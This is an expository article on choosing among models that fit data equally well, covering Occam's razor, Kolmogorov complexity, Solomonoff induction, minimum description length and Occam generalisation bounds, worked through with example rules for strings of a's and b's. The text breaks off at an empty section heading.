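# Simplicity and performance as criteria for choosing among models that fit the data equally well

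## Why a perfect fit leaves the choice of model open

Model selection is the task of using data to choose one model from several candidates. Scientists do it when they draw a curve through measurements, and machine-learning systems do it when they turn examples into a rule for new cases. The usual first test is how well each model fits the data, but many models often pass, so choosing among them requires another criterion. The oldest is Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest hypothesis that accounts for the facts. It is named after the medieval philosopher William of Ockham, though Aristotle had already recommended using fewer postulates. A rival criterion is to prefer the model that shows the best signs of performing well on unseen data.

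### Hypotheses and their errors

The basic vocabulary comes from statistical learning theory, the main mathematical account of learning from examples, which Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, sets out for philosophers. A hypothesis, or model, is a rule h that assigns an output to every possible input. A learning algorithm receives a training sample, which is a list of m inputs with their correct outputs (labels), and returns a hypothesis. Two quantities then matter:

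- The training error T(h) is the share of the m training examples that h gets wrong.
- The true error E(h) is the probability that h gets a new example wrong, when the new example comes from the same source as the training sample.

A learner can compute T(h) by counting, but it cannot compute E(h), the quantity the user cares about, because the source is unknown. A model generalises when it predicts correctly on data not used to fit it. An interpolating model is one with T(h) = 0.

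Sterkenburg points out that the procedure "return a hypothesis with the smallest training error" doesn't specify which hypothesis to return when several tie, so it is not quite an algorithm. Any working method must break the tie, and whatever makes it pick one hypothesis over another that fits equally well is its inductive bias. Designers sometimes build in this bias on purpose, for example by having the method return the shortest rule, but often it is a side effect of how the search runs.

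### Three rules for the same eight strings

Suppose a learner has to work out which strings of the letters a and b belong to some unknown set. A teacher marks ab, aabb and aaabbb as accepted, and a, b, ba, aab and abb as rejected. Here are three rules that get all eight right:

| Rule | What it accepts | abab | aaaabbbb | Accepted strings of at most eight letters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
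| A | some number of a's followed by the same number of b's | reject | accept | 4 |
| B | only ab, aabb and aaabbb | reject | reject | 3 |
| C | any string of even length that starts with a and ends with b | accept | accept | 85 |

(Rule C passes because a, b, aab and abb have odd length and ba starts with the wrong letter.) All three are interpolating models, and no two agree on both new strings.

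Nothing in the eight examples favours Rule A, though most people feel it is the right answer. There are 510 strings of one to eight letters. The teacher has labelled 8 of them, and each of the other 502 could go either way, so 2⁵⁰² rules for strings of these lengths, or about 10¹⁵¹, fit the examples. Exactly half of these rules accept aaaabbbb, so a vote among them would be tied. Muhlstein (2020), in *The Relativity of Induction*, calls this the underdetermination of induction and shows that more data does not remove it, because after any finite run of observations, every continuation that an algorithm could generate is still predicted by some hypothesis that fits those observations.

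Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, ran a version of this as an experiment. Their targets were functions that assign 0 or 1 to each of the 128 possible strings of seven bits. A learner saw 64 of the strings with their labels and had to predict the other 64. That leaves 2⁶⁴ functions, about 2 × 10¹⁹, with zero training error. A learner that picked one of these at random did no better than chance, as it should, since for every unseen string half of the surviving functions output 0 and half output 1. (The no-free-lunch theorems extend the point to learners of every kind, averaged over all possible targets.)

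What breaks the symmetry is a prior, an assignment of probability to the hypotheses before any data come in. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis after the data S:

P(h | S) = P(S | h) × P(h) / P(S).

If the labels contain no mistakes, P(S | h) is 1 for a hypothesis that fits and 0 for one that does not. Hence for two hypotheses that both fit, such as A and C,

P(A | S) / P(C | S) = P(A) / P(C).

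Someone who initially thought Rule A four times as probable as Rule C should still think so after seeing the eight examples. The data eliminate the rules that fail but don't change the relative probabilities that the prior gave the rest. One well-known prior gives more weight to hypotheses with lower Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces the hypothesis.

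The true error of each rule also depends on where new strings come from. If Rule A is correct and each of the 510 strings is equally likely, Rule B is wrong only on aaaabbbb, an error of 0.2%, while Rule C wrongly accepts 81 strings, an error of 15.9%. Rule B looks excellent here, although it only memorised the list, because almost every string should be rejected. If instead half the new strings are aaaabbbb and half are abab, Rules B and C are each wrong half the time.

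### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* that neural networks work with a wide enough set of hypotheses for this puzzle to matter in practice, not only in toy examples. A neural network computes its output from its input using a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training changes these in small steps to reduce the error on the training sample.

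The main experiment used CIFAR10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. Zhang and colleagues trained several standard networks twice, once with the true labels and once after replacing every training label with a random one. They changed nothing else about the network or the training settings. These are the results with no added devices against overfitting (the error of matching accidents of the sample that do not recur in new data):

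| Network | Training accuracy, true labels | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small Inception | 100% | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 100% | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers | 100% | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer | 100% | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

Surprisingly, the networks matched the random labels almost as perfectly as the real ones, as the second-to-last column shows, and training took only slightly longer. Their accuracy on new pictures, in the last column, was near the 10% expected from guessing because random labels contain nothing to learn. On ImageNet, which has about a million pictures in 1,000 categories, a larger Inception network still matched 95.20% of the random labels. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the CIFAR10 labels,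 the networks reached zero training error whatever the share of random labels, while the test error rose steadily towards 90% as that share grew.

This result rules out the classical explanation of why these networks predict well. Classical learning theory explains good prediction by limits on the set of hypotheses a method can reach. If the set is small or inflexible enough, then with high probability the training error is close to the true error for every hypothesis in it at once, so a good fit is a reliable sign of good prediction. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) argue in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* that a method with such limits would have had a high training error on the random labels. These networks did not, so their reachable set is not small in the required sense, yet they predict well when the labels are real.

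The experiment compares fits to two different sets of labels, but the problem of choice concerns many fits to one set. Another result of Zhang and colleagues addresses that problem. They proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can express any labelling of n inputs of d numbers each. CIFAR10 has 60,000 pictures, each made up of 3,072 colour values. A network with 123,072 parameters, about a tenth of the number in the smallest network in the table, therefore has some setting of its weights that labels every training picture correctly and every test picture wrongly. So there are models that fit the training data perfectly and predict terribly, but training does not usually produce them.

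The table's two columns for true labels give more direct evidence. All four networks reached 100% accuracy on the same correctly labelled pictures, so training error could not distinguish them, but their accuracy on new pictures ranged from about 50% to about 86%.

### Three reasons to prefer the simpler model

Occam's razor would break such ties, but people invoke it for different reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity* entry distinguishes the razor as a principle about what to believe from advice about which theory to work with. It also reports the philosopher Malcolm Forster's distinction between probable truth and predictive accuracy. Together, these distinctions give three reasons for choosing the simpler of two models: it is more likely to be true, it is more likely to predict well, or it takes fewer resources and is easier to use.

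The claim that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true can be expressed mathematically by giving simpler equations a higher prior probability, as Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys proposed in 1921. Jeffreys later suggested a prior of 2⁻ᵏ for a law written as a differential equation, where k is the sum of its order, its degree and the absolute values of its coefficients. Karl Popper objected that this can break the laws of probability. Every straight line is also a parabola whose squared term has coefficient zero, so "the law is a line" entails "the law is a parabola", and a statement can never be more probable than one it entails. The usual repair is to count as parabolas only the curves whose squared term is not zero. That makes the prior consistent, but it gives no reason to think that a law is more likely to be a line than a parabola. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial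 Superintelligence* (2025) discusses Occam's razor and finds no serious foundation for the belief that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. It traces the machine-learning arguments for simplicity to concerns about computation and prediction.

Prediction is a different aim, because a false model can predict very well. If Rule A is true, Rule B is false, yet it errs on only one string in 510 when all strings are equally likely. Sober (2026), in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, credits the statistician Hirotugu Akaike with the landmark work on prediction. In 1973 Akaike gave a formula that uses a model's fit and its number of adjustable parameters to estimate how accurately it will predict. The formula contains no assumption that models with few parameters are more often true.

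Convenience is the easiest justification to defend. A shorter model may take less memory, run faster and be easier to check. If two models predict equally well, these are good grounds for choosing between them, but they are not evidence about which is right. Sober makes the same point about beauty.

Much of the confusion about the razor comes from mixing up different reasons for preferring simple models. If we prefer them because they predict better, then simplicity is a performance proxy, a quantity available now that is used to estimate how well a model will generalise. It has no special standing among such proxies. *Is Complexity an Illusion?* (Bennett, 2024) defines a proxy as any relation that ranks hypotheses, which includes both short description and "weakness", a proxy that favours hypotheses that rule out less. A score on held-out data, meaning examples kept back from fitting, can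 also be used as a proxy.

A proxy can also fail, and people can test whether it does. Esmeir and Markovitch (2007), in *Occam's Razor Just Got Sharper*, ran such a test on decision trees, which classify a case by a sequence of questions. For many real-world data sets, they sampled trees from the version space, the set of all hypotheses consistent with the training data, and checked whether smaller trees were more accurate. They concluded that the results supported Occam's razor. This is decent evidence for decision trees on similar data, but it is hard to see how it could support a broader claim. Batterman and Woodward (2025), in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, argue that a preference for simplicity helps generalisation only to the extent that it encodes real features of the domain. If so, a measure of simplicity that works for photographs may do badly on other kinds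 of data.

### Breaking a tie and giving up fit

So far every candidate has fitted the data perfectly. But "prefer the simpler model" is often advice to accept a worse fit, which has a different justification from choosing the simplest of several models that fit equally well.

Suppose the teacher adds a ninth example and marks aabbb as accepted. Rule A now gets one example in nine wrong. A new rule, "Rule A, and also aabbb", gets them all right. A method that uses simplicity only to break ties has to discard Rule A, however simple it is, because it no longer ties. A method that trades fit for simplicity minimises a sum such as

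T(h) + λ × C(h),

where C(h) is some measure of the complexity of h and λ is the price of a unit of complexity. It keeps Rule A whenever the exception would add more than 1/9 to the penalty. Tie-breaking is the limiting case of a very small price: with m examples the training error moves in steps of 1/m, so a penalty that never varies by as much as 1/m can decide only between hypotheses with equal fit.

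The right policy depends on whether the teacher mislabeled aabbb. If some labels are wrong, a model that matches every label also matches the errors. When this noise gives even the best possible model a true error of q, a model that fits the training data perfectly has a training error of zero but a true error of at least q, and more data cannot close that gap. This is the standard reason for giving up some fit, and it doesn't apply when the labels are all correct.

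Statisticians' criteria show the same division. The Akaike information criterion and the Bayesian information criterion both favor better fit and penalize each adjustable parameter, but the Bayesian penalty is log(n)/2 times as large for n data points, or about 3.5 times as large at n = 1,000. The two criteria can therefore select different models when an extra parameter improves the fit. But when two models fit equally well, both select the one with fewer parameters.

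Sterkenburg and colleagues use "regularisation" only for methods that give up fit, and "inductive bias" for methods that only choose among interpolating models. They make this distinction because the classical theorems, which concern the flexibility of whole classes of models, support regularisation, and they know of no comparable theorem for preferring one simple interpolating model to another. In practice, it can be hard to tell from a method's design which of the two it is doing. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, appears to trade fit for smaller weights. But when Zhang and colleagues added weight decay and random cropping of the pictures to the training of their small Inception network, its test accuracy rose from 85.75% to 89.05% while its training accuracy stayed at 100%. The two additions had changed which of the perfectly fitting models the network ended up with.

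## Program length as a measure of simplicity

Choosing models for their simplicity requires a measure of simplicity that applies to every candidate. Counting adjustable parameters works for polynomials, but Rules A, B and C have no parameters. The most general proposal is to write each model as a computer program and count the program's bits. Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin developed this idea independently in the 1960s. Solomonoff was first, and he wanted to use it to set the prior probabilities that Bayes' rule requires as input.

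### Kolmogorov complexity

Fix a universal machine U, meaning a computer that can run any program that any other computer can run. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes U print x and stop:

K(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x },

where |p| is the number of bits in the program p. Hypotheses have a complexity too: K(h) is the length of the shortest program that takes any input and returns the output that h assigns to it.

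*A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* (Grünwald, 2004) illustrates the idea with three sequences of 10,000 bits. The first repeats 0001, and a one-line loop can print it. The second comes from tossing a fair coin, and the shortest program that prints it almost certainly has to contain the whole sequence. The third is also random, but 0 is about four times as common as 1, so a good code can shorten it to about 7,200 bits.

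Most strings, like the coin tosses, have no program much shorter than themselves. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one string in 1,000 has a program that saves more than 10 bits. Finding a much shorter program is therefore good evidence that the string has a regularity.

### From lengths to probabilities

Solomonoff's first idea was to give every program of n bits a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, the chance of producing it with n coin tosses. On an ordinary machine, these weights can add up to infinity. If every string of bits is a program, the 2ⁿ programs of each length n have a total weight of 1, and there are infinitely many lengths. Li and Vitanyi (1992), in *Inductive Reasoning and Kolmogorov Complexity*, describe the solution that Leonid Levin, Péter Gács and Chaitin developed in the 1970s, which uses a machine whose programs are prefix-free.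 This means that no program is the beginning of another, so if 10 is a program, 100 and 1011 are not.

For prefix-free programs of lengths l₁, l₂, l₃ and so on, the Kraft inequality holds:

2^(−l₁) + 2^(−l₂) + 2^(−l₃) + … ≤ 1.

If a fair coin is tossed forever, the probability that the tosses begin with a given program of length l is 2^(−l), the program's weight. The tosses cannot begin with two different programs, because one would then be the beginning of the other, so the weights sum to at most 1. For example, the programs 0, 10, 110 and 111 have weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which sum to exactly 1, so no fifth program can be added.

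The universal prior gives each hypothesis a weight of about

P(h) = 2^(−K(h)),

so a hypothesis whose shortest program is 10 bits shorter gets about 1,000 times the weight. A variant adds up the weights of all the programs that compute h, not only the shortest. Li and Vitanyi prove that the two versions differ by at most a constant factor. A hypothesis therefore can't get a high weight from a crowd of long programs alone: if enough long programs compute it, a short one does too.

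Conversely, for any list of lengths that satisfies the Kraft inequality, there is a prefix-free code with those lengths. For any prior P, one can therefore build a code in which h takes about log₂(1/P(h)) bits. Every prior is a preference for short descriptions in some language, so which hypotheses count as simple depends heavily on the choice of language.

### A weighted vote of programs

Solomonoff used these weights to predict a sequence of bits. Suppose the bits so far are x. Let M(x) be the sum of 2^(−|p|) over all programs p whose output begins with x, leaving out any program that merely extends another one in the sum. The probability that the next bit is 1 is then

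P(1 | x) = M(x1) / M(x).

Some programs print x and then nothing more, so the probabilities of 0 and 1 can add up to slightly less than 1 and need rescaling. Each new bit eliminates the programs that did not print it, and the rest keep their original weights. The prediction combines the outputs of all the remaining programs according to these weights.

A vote among all the programs that fit the data, in which each extra bit halves a program's weight, can give a different prediction from the shortest program alone. Suppose that only four programs fit the data: one of 10 bits that predicts 0, and three of 11 bits that predict 1. Together, the three longer programs have one and a half times the weight of the shortest, so the vote gives 1 a probability of 60%. Vitányi and Li (2008), in *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity*, give a similar example with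 a biased coin. There is a 2/3 probability that the coin's chance of heads is 1/3, and a 1/3 probability that it is 2/3. Under the more probable hypothesis, the chance of heads is 1/3, but the best prediction is the weighted average over both hypotheses, which is 4/9.

Li and Vitanyi credit Epicurus with the idea of keeping every explanation that fits the data, and Ockham with the idea of giving simpler ones more weight. A weighted vote among these explanations is the better choice when only predictions are needed. Someone who needs a single rule to inspect or publish would naturally pick the explanation with the largest weight, usually by choosing the shortest program.

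### The invariance theorem

K(x) depends on the machine U, and another machine V will generally give another number. The invariance theorem limits the difference. For any two universal machines U and V there is a constant c such that, for every x,

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c.

This holds because U is universal and can therefore run an interpreter for V's programs. Putting that interpreter in front of the shortest program for x on V gives a program for x on U, so K_U(x) is at most K_V(x) plus the length of the interpreter. The same argument with the machines swapped gives the other direction. The constant c is the length of the longer interpreter, which does not depend on x.

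The choice of machine matters little for the description of long data, since an interpreter of 1,000 bits is a negligible part of the description of a billion-bit file. It can matter much more when choosing between hypotheses that fit equally well, because that choice depends on the difference between two complexities. If A is simpler than C by g bits on one machine, the theorem guarantees the same order on the other only when g is more than 2c, since the two lengths can each shift by up to c in opposite directions. With c = 1,000, changing machines can change the odds of A against C by a factor of up to 2²⁰⁰⁰. The data don't correct this, because hypotheses that fit equally well keep their prior odds.

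Sterkenburg (2026) explains in *Solomonoff Induction* that the invariance theorem is weaker than it sounds. For any two fixed machines, the difference in complexity per bit shrinks to zero as the sequence gets longer, but if the sequence is fixed first, we can choose two machines that make the difference as large as we like. The second case applies to model selection, because the data are finite and someone has to choose the machine. Muhlstein proves a matching result for hypotheses: given any finite set of hypotheses consistent with the data so far, and any ordering of them, some universal language ranks them by length in that order. One can construct such a language by reserving a few short codes for the favoured hypotheses and leaving the rest of the language unchanged.

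### The three rules in two languages

The rules for strings of a's and b's show the effect on a small scale. All of them fit the teacher's eight labels, so we should choose the shortest. We count each character as 3 bits, which is enough because each notation below uses at most eight symbols.

Regular expressions are the search patterns used in text editors. A dot matches any letter, a star repeats the bracketed group before it zero or more times, and a bar means "or". Rule C, strings of even length that start with a and end with b, is `a(..)*b`, which has 7 characters. Rule B, the memorised list, is `ab|aabb|aaabbb`, which has 14. Factoring out shared letters, as in `ab|aa(b|abb)b`, shortens it to 13. No regular expression describes Rule A, some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. A machine that matches regular expressions has a fixed number of internal states, so two different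 numbers of a's must leave it in the same state, and it can't then require a different number of b's for each.

A context-free grammar is a set of rewriting rules that generate strings from a start symbol S. Rule A, `S→aSb|ab`, replaces S with aSb any number of times and then with ab. It has 8 characters. Rule B, `S→ab|aabb|aaabbb`, has 16. Rule C, `S→aT;T→b|XXT;X→a|b`, has 18, including the semicolons that separate its rules. It uses two helper symbols, T for a string of odd length that ends in b and X for any letter.

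| Rule | As a regular expression | As a grammar |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A: a's, then equally many b's | impossible | 8 characters, 24 bits |
| B: the memorised list | 14 characters, 42 bits | 16 characters, 48 bits |
| C: even length, from a to b | 7 characters, 21 bits | 18 characters, 54 bits |

(A search by hand produced these grammars. Rule A leads by enough that a slightly better one for B or C would not matter.)

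With a prior of 2^(−length), someone who writes in regular expressions prefers C to B by 2²¹ to 1, about two million to one, and gives A zero probability. Someone who writes in grammars prefers A to C by 2³⁰ to 1, about a billion to one. Both have seen the same eight labels and followed Occam's razor, but they disagree about abab, which C accepts and A rejects.

Neither notation is universal, so the invariance theorem doesn't yet apply, but either can easily be built into a universal machine. One such machine, U₁, reads one bit and then treats the rest of its input as a regular expression if the bit is 0, or as an ordinary program for U if the bit is 1. A second machine, U₂, does the same with grammars. On U₁, Rule C takes at most 22 bits plus a few to mark the end, and Rule A is shorter only if U has a program for it that is about as short. On U₂, Rule A takes at most 25 bits plus an end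 marker. The constant between U₁ and U₂ is roughly the size of a regular-expression matcher or a grammar parser, perhaps a few thousand bits. That is tiny compared with a large data set but much larger than the 8 bits in eight labels.

*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) shows with a simple example that which of two programs is shorter can depend on the machine that runs them. After ten zeros, most people expect another zero, and in Python a program that prints zeros forever is shorter than one that prints ten zeros and then ones. On a "gruesome" universal machine, the second program is shorter. The name comes from Nelson Goodman's predicate "grue", which applies to already observed things that are green and to unobserved things that are blue. Every emerald seen so far is both green and grue, and "all emeralds are green" is the simpler hypothesis only in a language where "green"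 is a basic word and "grue" is not.

### What people compute instead

No program can compute K for every string. Suppose one could. Another program could then use it to check strings in order and print the first whose complexity is greater than n. This second program has a fixed length apart from the number n, which takes only about 2 log₂(n) bits to write, so for large n the whole program is shorter than n bits. But it would print a string that no program of n bits or fewer can print, which is a contradiction.

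It is possible to approach K(x) from above. Run all programs in parallel, a few steps at a time, and note the shortest that has printed x so far. The estimate can only fall. But as Li and Vitanyi point out, nobody can ever tell how far it still has to go, since a shorter program may still be running. (K itself charges nothing for running time, though some later measures do.)

Solomonoff's predictions are harder still to compute, because the estimates can move both up and down on the way to the right value. Sterkenburg uses a version of an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam to show that no computable substitute can have the same scope, because every computable predictor fails to learn some sequence that a program can generate. One can build such a sequence by always choosing a next bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most 50%.

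In practice, people give up generality and pick a language restricted enough for them to find the shortest description. Grünwald describes this as the basic idea of the minimum description length (MDL) principle. In its two-part form, MDL chooses the hypothesis H that minimises

L(H) + L(D | H),

where L(H) is the number of bits needed to describe the hypothesis and L(D | H) is the number needed to describe the data D with its help. The formula follows from Bayes' rule. The most probable hypothesis is the one with the largest product P(D | H) × P(H). Taking −log₂ of the product turns it into the sum −log₂ P(D | H) − log₂ P(H), and each term is a code length. Vitányi and Li study an ideal version that puts K in place of L in both terms, and show when it agrees with Bayes' rule under the universal prior. Roughly, the data must look like a typical product of the hypothesis, with no further pattern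 in them.

When the labels contain no mistakes, an interpolating model leaves nothing more to encode, so L(D | H) is 0 and MDL selects the shortest such model. But MDL also compares these models with hypotheses that don't fit the data. The hypothesis "each label is a coin toss" takes almost no bits to state and needs one bit per label, so it describes the teacher's eight labels in about 8 bits. Rule A takes 24 bits in the grammar language. MDL would therefore select the coin-toss hypothesis over all three rules, and A would give a shorter description only after about 24 labels.

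Grünwald acknowledges that the procedure is "in danger of becoming arbitrary". There is only one reasonable choice for L(D | H), but a hypothesis can have a very long description under one code and a short one under another. Jorma Rissanen, who introduced MDL, at first chose the code for hypotheses to do as well as possible on the worst possible data. He later replaced the two parts with a single code for each class of models, which avoids encoding individual hypotheses but still requires someone to choose the classes.

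Another substitute is a file compressor. Lempel-Ziv compressors, including the one behind zip files, replace a repeated passage with a pointer to its earlier occurrence. Researchers have used the compressed length to measure the simplicity of functions that neural networks compute. Adding the length of the decompressor gives an upper limit on K, but this limit can be far above K. For example, a program of fixed size can print the first n digits of π when given n, but a compressor that looks for repeated passages can barely shorten them.

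### Badly chosen machines

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) examine how much harm a bad choice of machine can do to AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter defined. AIXI starts with a universal prior over all computable environments and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. For any computable way of behaving, Leike and Hutter construct a "dogmatic" universal prior that makes AIXI follow it.

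The prior puts most of its weight on an environment that looks normal as long as the agent follows the chosen behaviour, but never gives any reward again after the first deviation. An agent that follows the behaviour therefore never sees evidence against this environment. AIXI deviates only if it expects the chosen behaviour to yield less than some small reward ε. In a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, such a prior can keep AIXI following a policy that predicts only every third bit correctly, which is worse than guessing.

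The bad machine is not even remote from the good one in the sense of the invariance theorem. Running the ordinary machine's programs on the dogmatic one costs only log₂(1/ε) extra bits, or 10 bits for ε = 0.001. (The cost in the other direction depends on how complicated the chosen behaviour is.)

These results concern an agent whose actions determine what it sees, and they don't carry over directly to prediction. A predictor sees the next bit whatever it predicted, so it can learn from its mistakes. If some program generates the sequence, the sequence's complexity limits the number of mistakes, and changing the machine changes that limit only by a constant. But Leike and Hutter note a similar problem with short data. If someone picks a machine that has no program of m bits or fewer, the limit is above m and guarantees nothing about the first m predictions. Choosing between models that fit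 a fixed sample is more like predicting short data than predicting over the long run.

### Large data, natural machines and background knowledge

The usual defence is that the choice of machine stops mattering with enough data. *Realism about the external world* (2026) puts it in terms of Solomonoff's weights: for any two universal machines U and V there are positive constants c and C such that

c × M_U(x) ≤ M_V(x) ≤ C × M_U(x)

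for every x. The same work reports that theorists in this field therefore rely only on results that hold for every universal machine. One such result is that, if a computable process generates the data, the predictions of any two Solomonoff priors almost certainly converge.

Neth accepts this but finds a dilemma in it. Convergence holds for the true Solomonoff priors, which nobody can compute, and different computable approximations do not always converge. Defenders can therefore use convergence to answer the charge of arbitrariness, or approximations to answer the charge of uselessness, but not both. The two languages above show how convergence can fail. If the learner who uses regular expressions and the learner who uses grammars both see endless examples of Rule A, the grammar learner soon settles on it. The other never can, because every regular expression disagrees with Rule A about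 infinitely many strings.

The appeal to large data also weakens the case for simplicity. Sterkenburg points out that Solomonoff's predictors succeed in the long run because they give every computable hypothesis some weight. The proof doesn't depend on short programs getting more weight, and a prior that favoured long programs over short ones, up to any chosen length, would also converge. So enough data to make the choice of machine irrelevant would make Occam's razor irrelevant too. When data are scarce, which hypothesis the razor favours depends on the machine.

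Another response is to look for a natural machine. Leike and Hutter describe a 2010 attempt by Markus Müller, who imagined machines simulating one another at random, with shorter interpreters more likely, and asked which machines would come up most often in the long run. But the process has no stable distribution. Hutter had suggested requiring a short interpreter to and from some reference machine, but then someone has to choose the reference machine. Averaging over all universal machines doesn't help either. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) shows that such an average is equivalent to an ordinary Solomonoff prior on some machine, so one has to choose the weights in the average instead of the machine.

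In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) agree that "simplicity" can describe any preference. They propose measuring a program's length relative to the information the learner already has, which they call the learner's vantage point, instead of seeking an absolute measure. The machine gets a second input q, which contains everything the learner can look up, and programs can read q without its contents counting toward their length. For example, a machine with an empty memory needs a long program to output the text of *Hamlet*, but a machine with internet access needs only a short download command. They argue that the choice of language is then no longer a separate problem, because q contains an interpreter for every language the learner knows.

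Their main theorem compares this relative version of Solomonoff prediction with any rival predictor p. The measure of error is log loss, which is the sum of −log₂ of the probabilities that a predictor gave to the bits that actually occurred. Up to a constant,

(loss of the Solomonoff predictor) − (loss of p) ≤ information about the data that p contains and q lacks.

The right-hand side is how many bits shorter the description of the data becomes when someone who already has q also gets p's code. A rival can therefore win by a wide margin only if its author has built in facts about the data that the learner couldn't look up. Ebtekar and colleagues also prove that no short program can be expected to create much information of this kind from nothing.

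Their running example uses whole numbers from 0 to 18, with arithmetic that wraps around at 19. An unknown function sends 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Both x and x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) fit these examples, but for the input 0 they give 0 and 9 respectively. Someone could choose x after seeing one example, but could pick out the cubic only after seeing all three, because its formula contains all three inputs. They consider this a reason to prefer x that does not depend on a feeling that lines are simpler than cubics.

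The relative version is no more computable than the original, and Ebtekar and colleagues offer it as an ideal to approximate. Sterkenburg doubts that such an ideal gives much guidance, because any computable method counts as an approximation under some choice of universal machine and limits on computation. The theorem only limits how much worse the Solomonoff predictor can do than a rival, so it does not show which of two rules that fit the data is true. Its hidden constant still depends on the underlying machine, although Ebtekar and colleagues argue that a sensible choice of machine keeps the constant small.

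The proposal does change the kind of answer to expect in a case like the teacher's eight strings. Suppose a learner already has both a regular-expression matcher and a grammar parser, and calling either one takes the same number of bits. Not counting the call and the end marker, Rule C then takes 21 bits and Rule A takes 24, so the odds favor C by only 8 to 1. If the call to the parser were 4 bits shorter, they would favor A by 2 to 1. With odds this close, one more label can decide between the rules. If the teacher rejects abab, C is ruled out, and A is much more probable than B.

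## Whether shorter hypotheses are guaranteed to predict better

A prior that favours short programs assumes that simplicity matters. Learning theory proves that a short hypothesis which fits enough data will probably predict well, whatever process generates the data. But the proof works for any code fixed in advance, so it gives no special support to hypotheses that are simple in the ordinary sense.

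### The bound and its proof

Choose a prefix-free code for hypotheses before seeing any data, and write |h| for the number of bits in the codeword of h. Then draw m labelled examples independently from one source. With probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis h with zero training error satisfies

E(h) ≤ (|h| ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m.

The proof has three steps.

1. Take one hypothesis with a true error above ε. Each example exposes it with probability greater than ε, so it survives all m examples with probability less than (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm).
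2. Give each hypothesis its own threshold ε(h), equal to the right-hand side of the bound. Then e^(−ε(h)m) equals δ × 2^(−|h|), so a long hypothesis has a looser threshold and a smaller chance of slipping through.
3. Add up these chances over all hypotheses. By the Kraft inequality the terms 2^(−|h|) sum to at most 1, so the probability that any hypothesis survives with a true error above its threshold is at most δ.

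Because the bound covers all hypotheses at once, the learner can look at the data first and then choose freely among those that fit.

With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, a hypothesis of 100 bits has a true error of at most 0.7%, and one of 5,000 bits has a true error of at most 35%. Beyond about 14,400 bits the limit is above 100%, so it guarantees nothing. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, proves a version for hypotheses that get some training examples wrong:

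E(h) ≤ T(h) + √((|h| ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2m).

This version gives a limit of 6% for a 100-bit hypothesis with no training errors, so taking the perfect fit into account makes the guarantee much tighter.

The teacher's eight strings are far too few for either version. Rule A takes 24 bits as a grammar, which gives a limit of 245%. If Rule A fit 200 strings drawn at random, the limit would fall to just under 10%.

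### Any code fixed in advance earns the same guarantee

The proof does not require short codewords to belong to simple rules. An odd rule, such as "accept a string if its length is a multiple of 17", can have the one-bit codeword 0 if a 1 is put in front of every other codeword. If this rule fits 10,000 examples, its true error is at most 0.04%, compared with a bound of 0.7% for an ordinary 100-bit rule. The extra bit raises the bound for every other rule by less than 0.01 percentage points.

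If the odd rule were often wrong, it would almost certainly have failed on some of the 10,000 examples. So a person who names one odd rule in advance and then sees it pass such a test has excellent evidence for it.

The guarantee fails only if someone chooses the code after seeing the data. A rule that lists the correct answers to all 10,000 examples and rejects everything else also fits perfectly. Anyone who has seen the data could give that rule a one-bit name, but it may still be wrong about most new cases. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) states the general requirement that there be a finite set of descriptions and a decoder that turns each one into a hypothesis, both fixed before the data arrive.

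*"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010), by the statistician Cosma Shalizi, gives a similar guarantee for a set of rules most of which would be extremely long programs. Shalizi numbers all possible rules and considers only those whose number is p^(p^p), where p is a prime no greater than the number of examples. For 10,000 examples there are 1,229 such rules. If one of them fits all the examples, then with 95% confidence its true error is at most about 0.1%. Shalizi concludes that the proof for short rules works because there are few of them, and that their simplicity plays no part in it.

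These rules could be called simple in Kolmogorov's sense, since "rule number p^(p^p)" is a short description. But the members of any list that someone can specify briefly in advance also have short descriptions in any language that can refer to the list.

People with different codes can all have valid guarantees. Suppose Rules A and C both fit 200 random strings. Someone who writes grammars has a limit of 9.8% on A's error rate, and someone who writes regular expressions has a limit of 8.8% on C's. At least one rule is wrong wherever the two disagree, so if both limits hold, they can disagree on at most 18.6% of new strings from the same source. Together, the guarantees therefore limit how much the choice between the rules can matter.

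However, the bound only gives an upper limit on each hypothesis's true error, so it doesn't rank A and C. A 100-bit rule with a limit of 0.7% might have a true error of 0.5%, while a 5,000-bit rule with a limit of 35% might have a true error of zero. The shorter rule has the better guarantee, which is a cautious reason to choose it but not evidence that the longer rule predicts worse.

### Occam algorithms and Herrmann's objection

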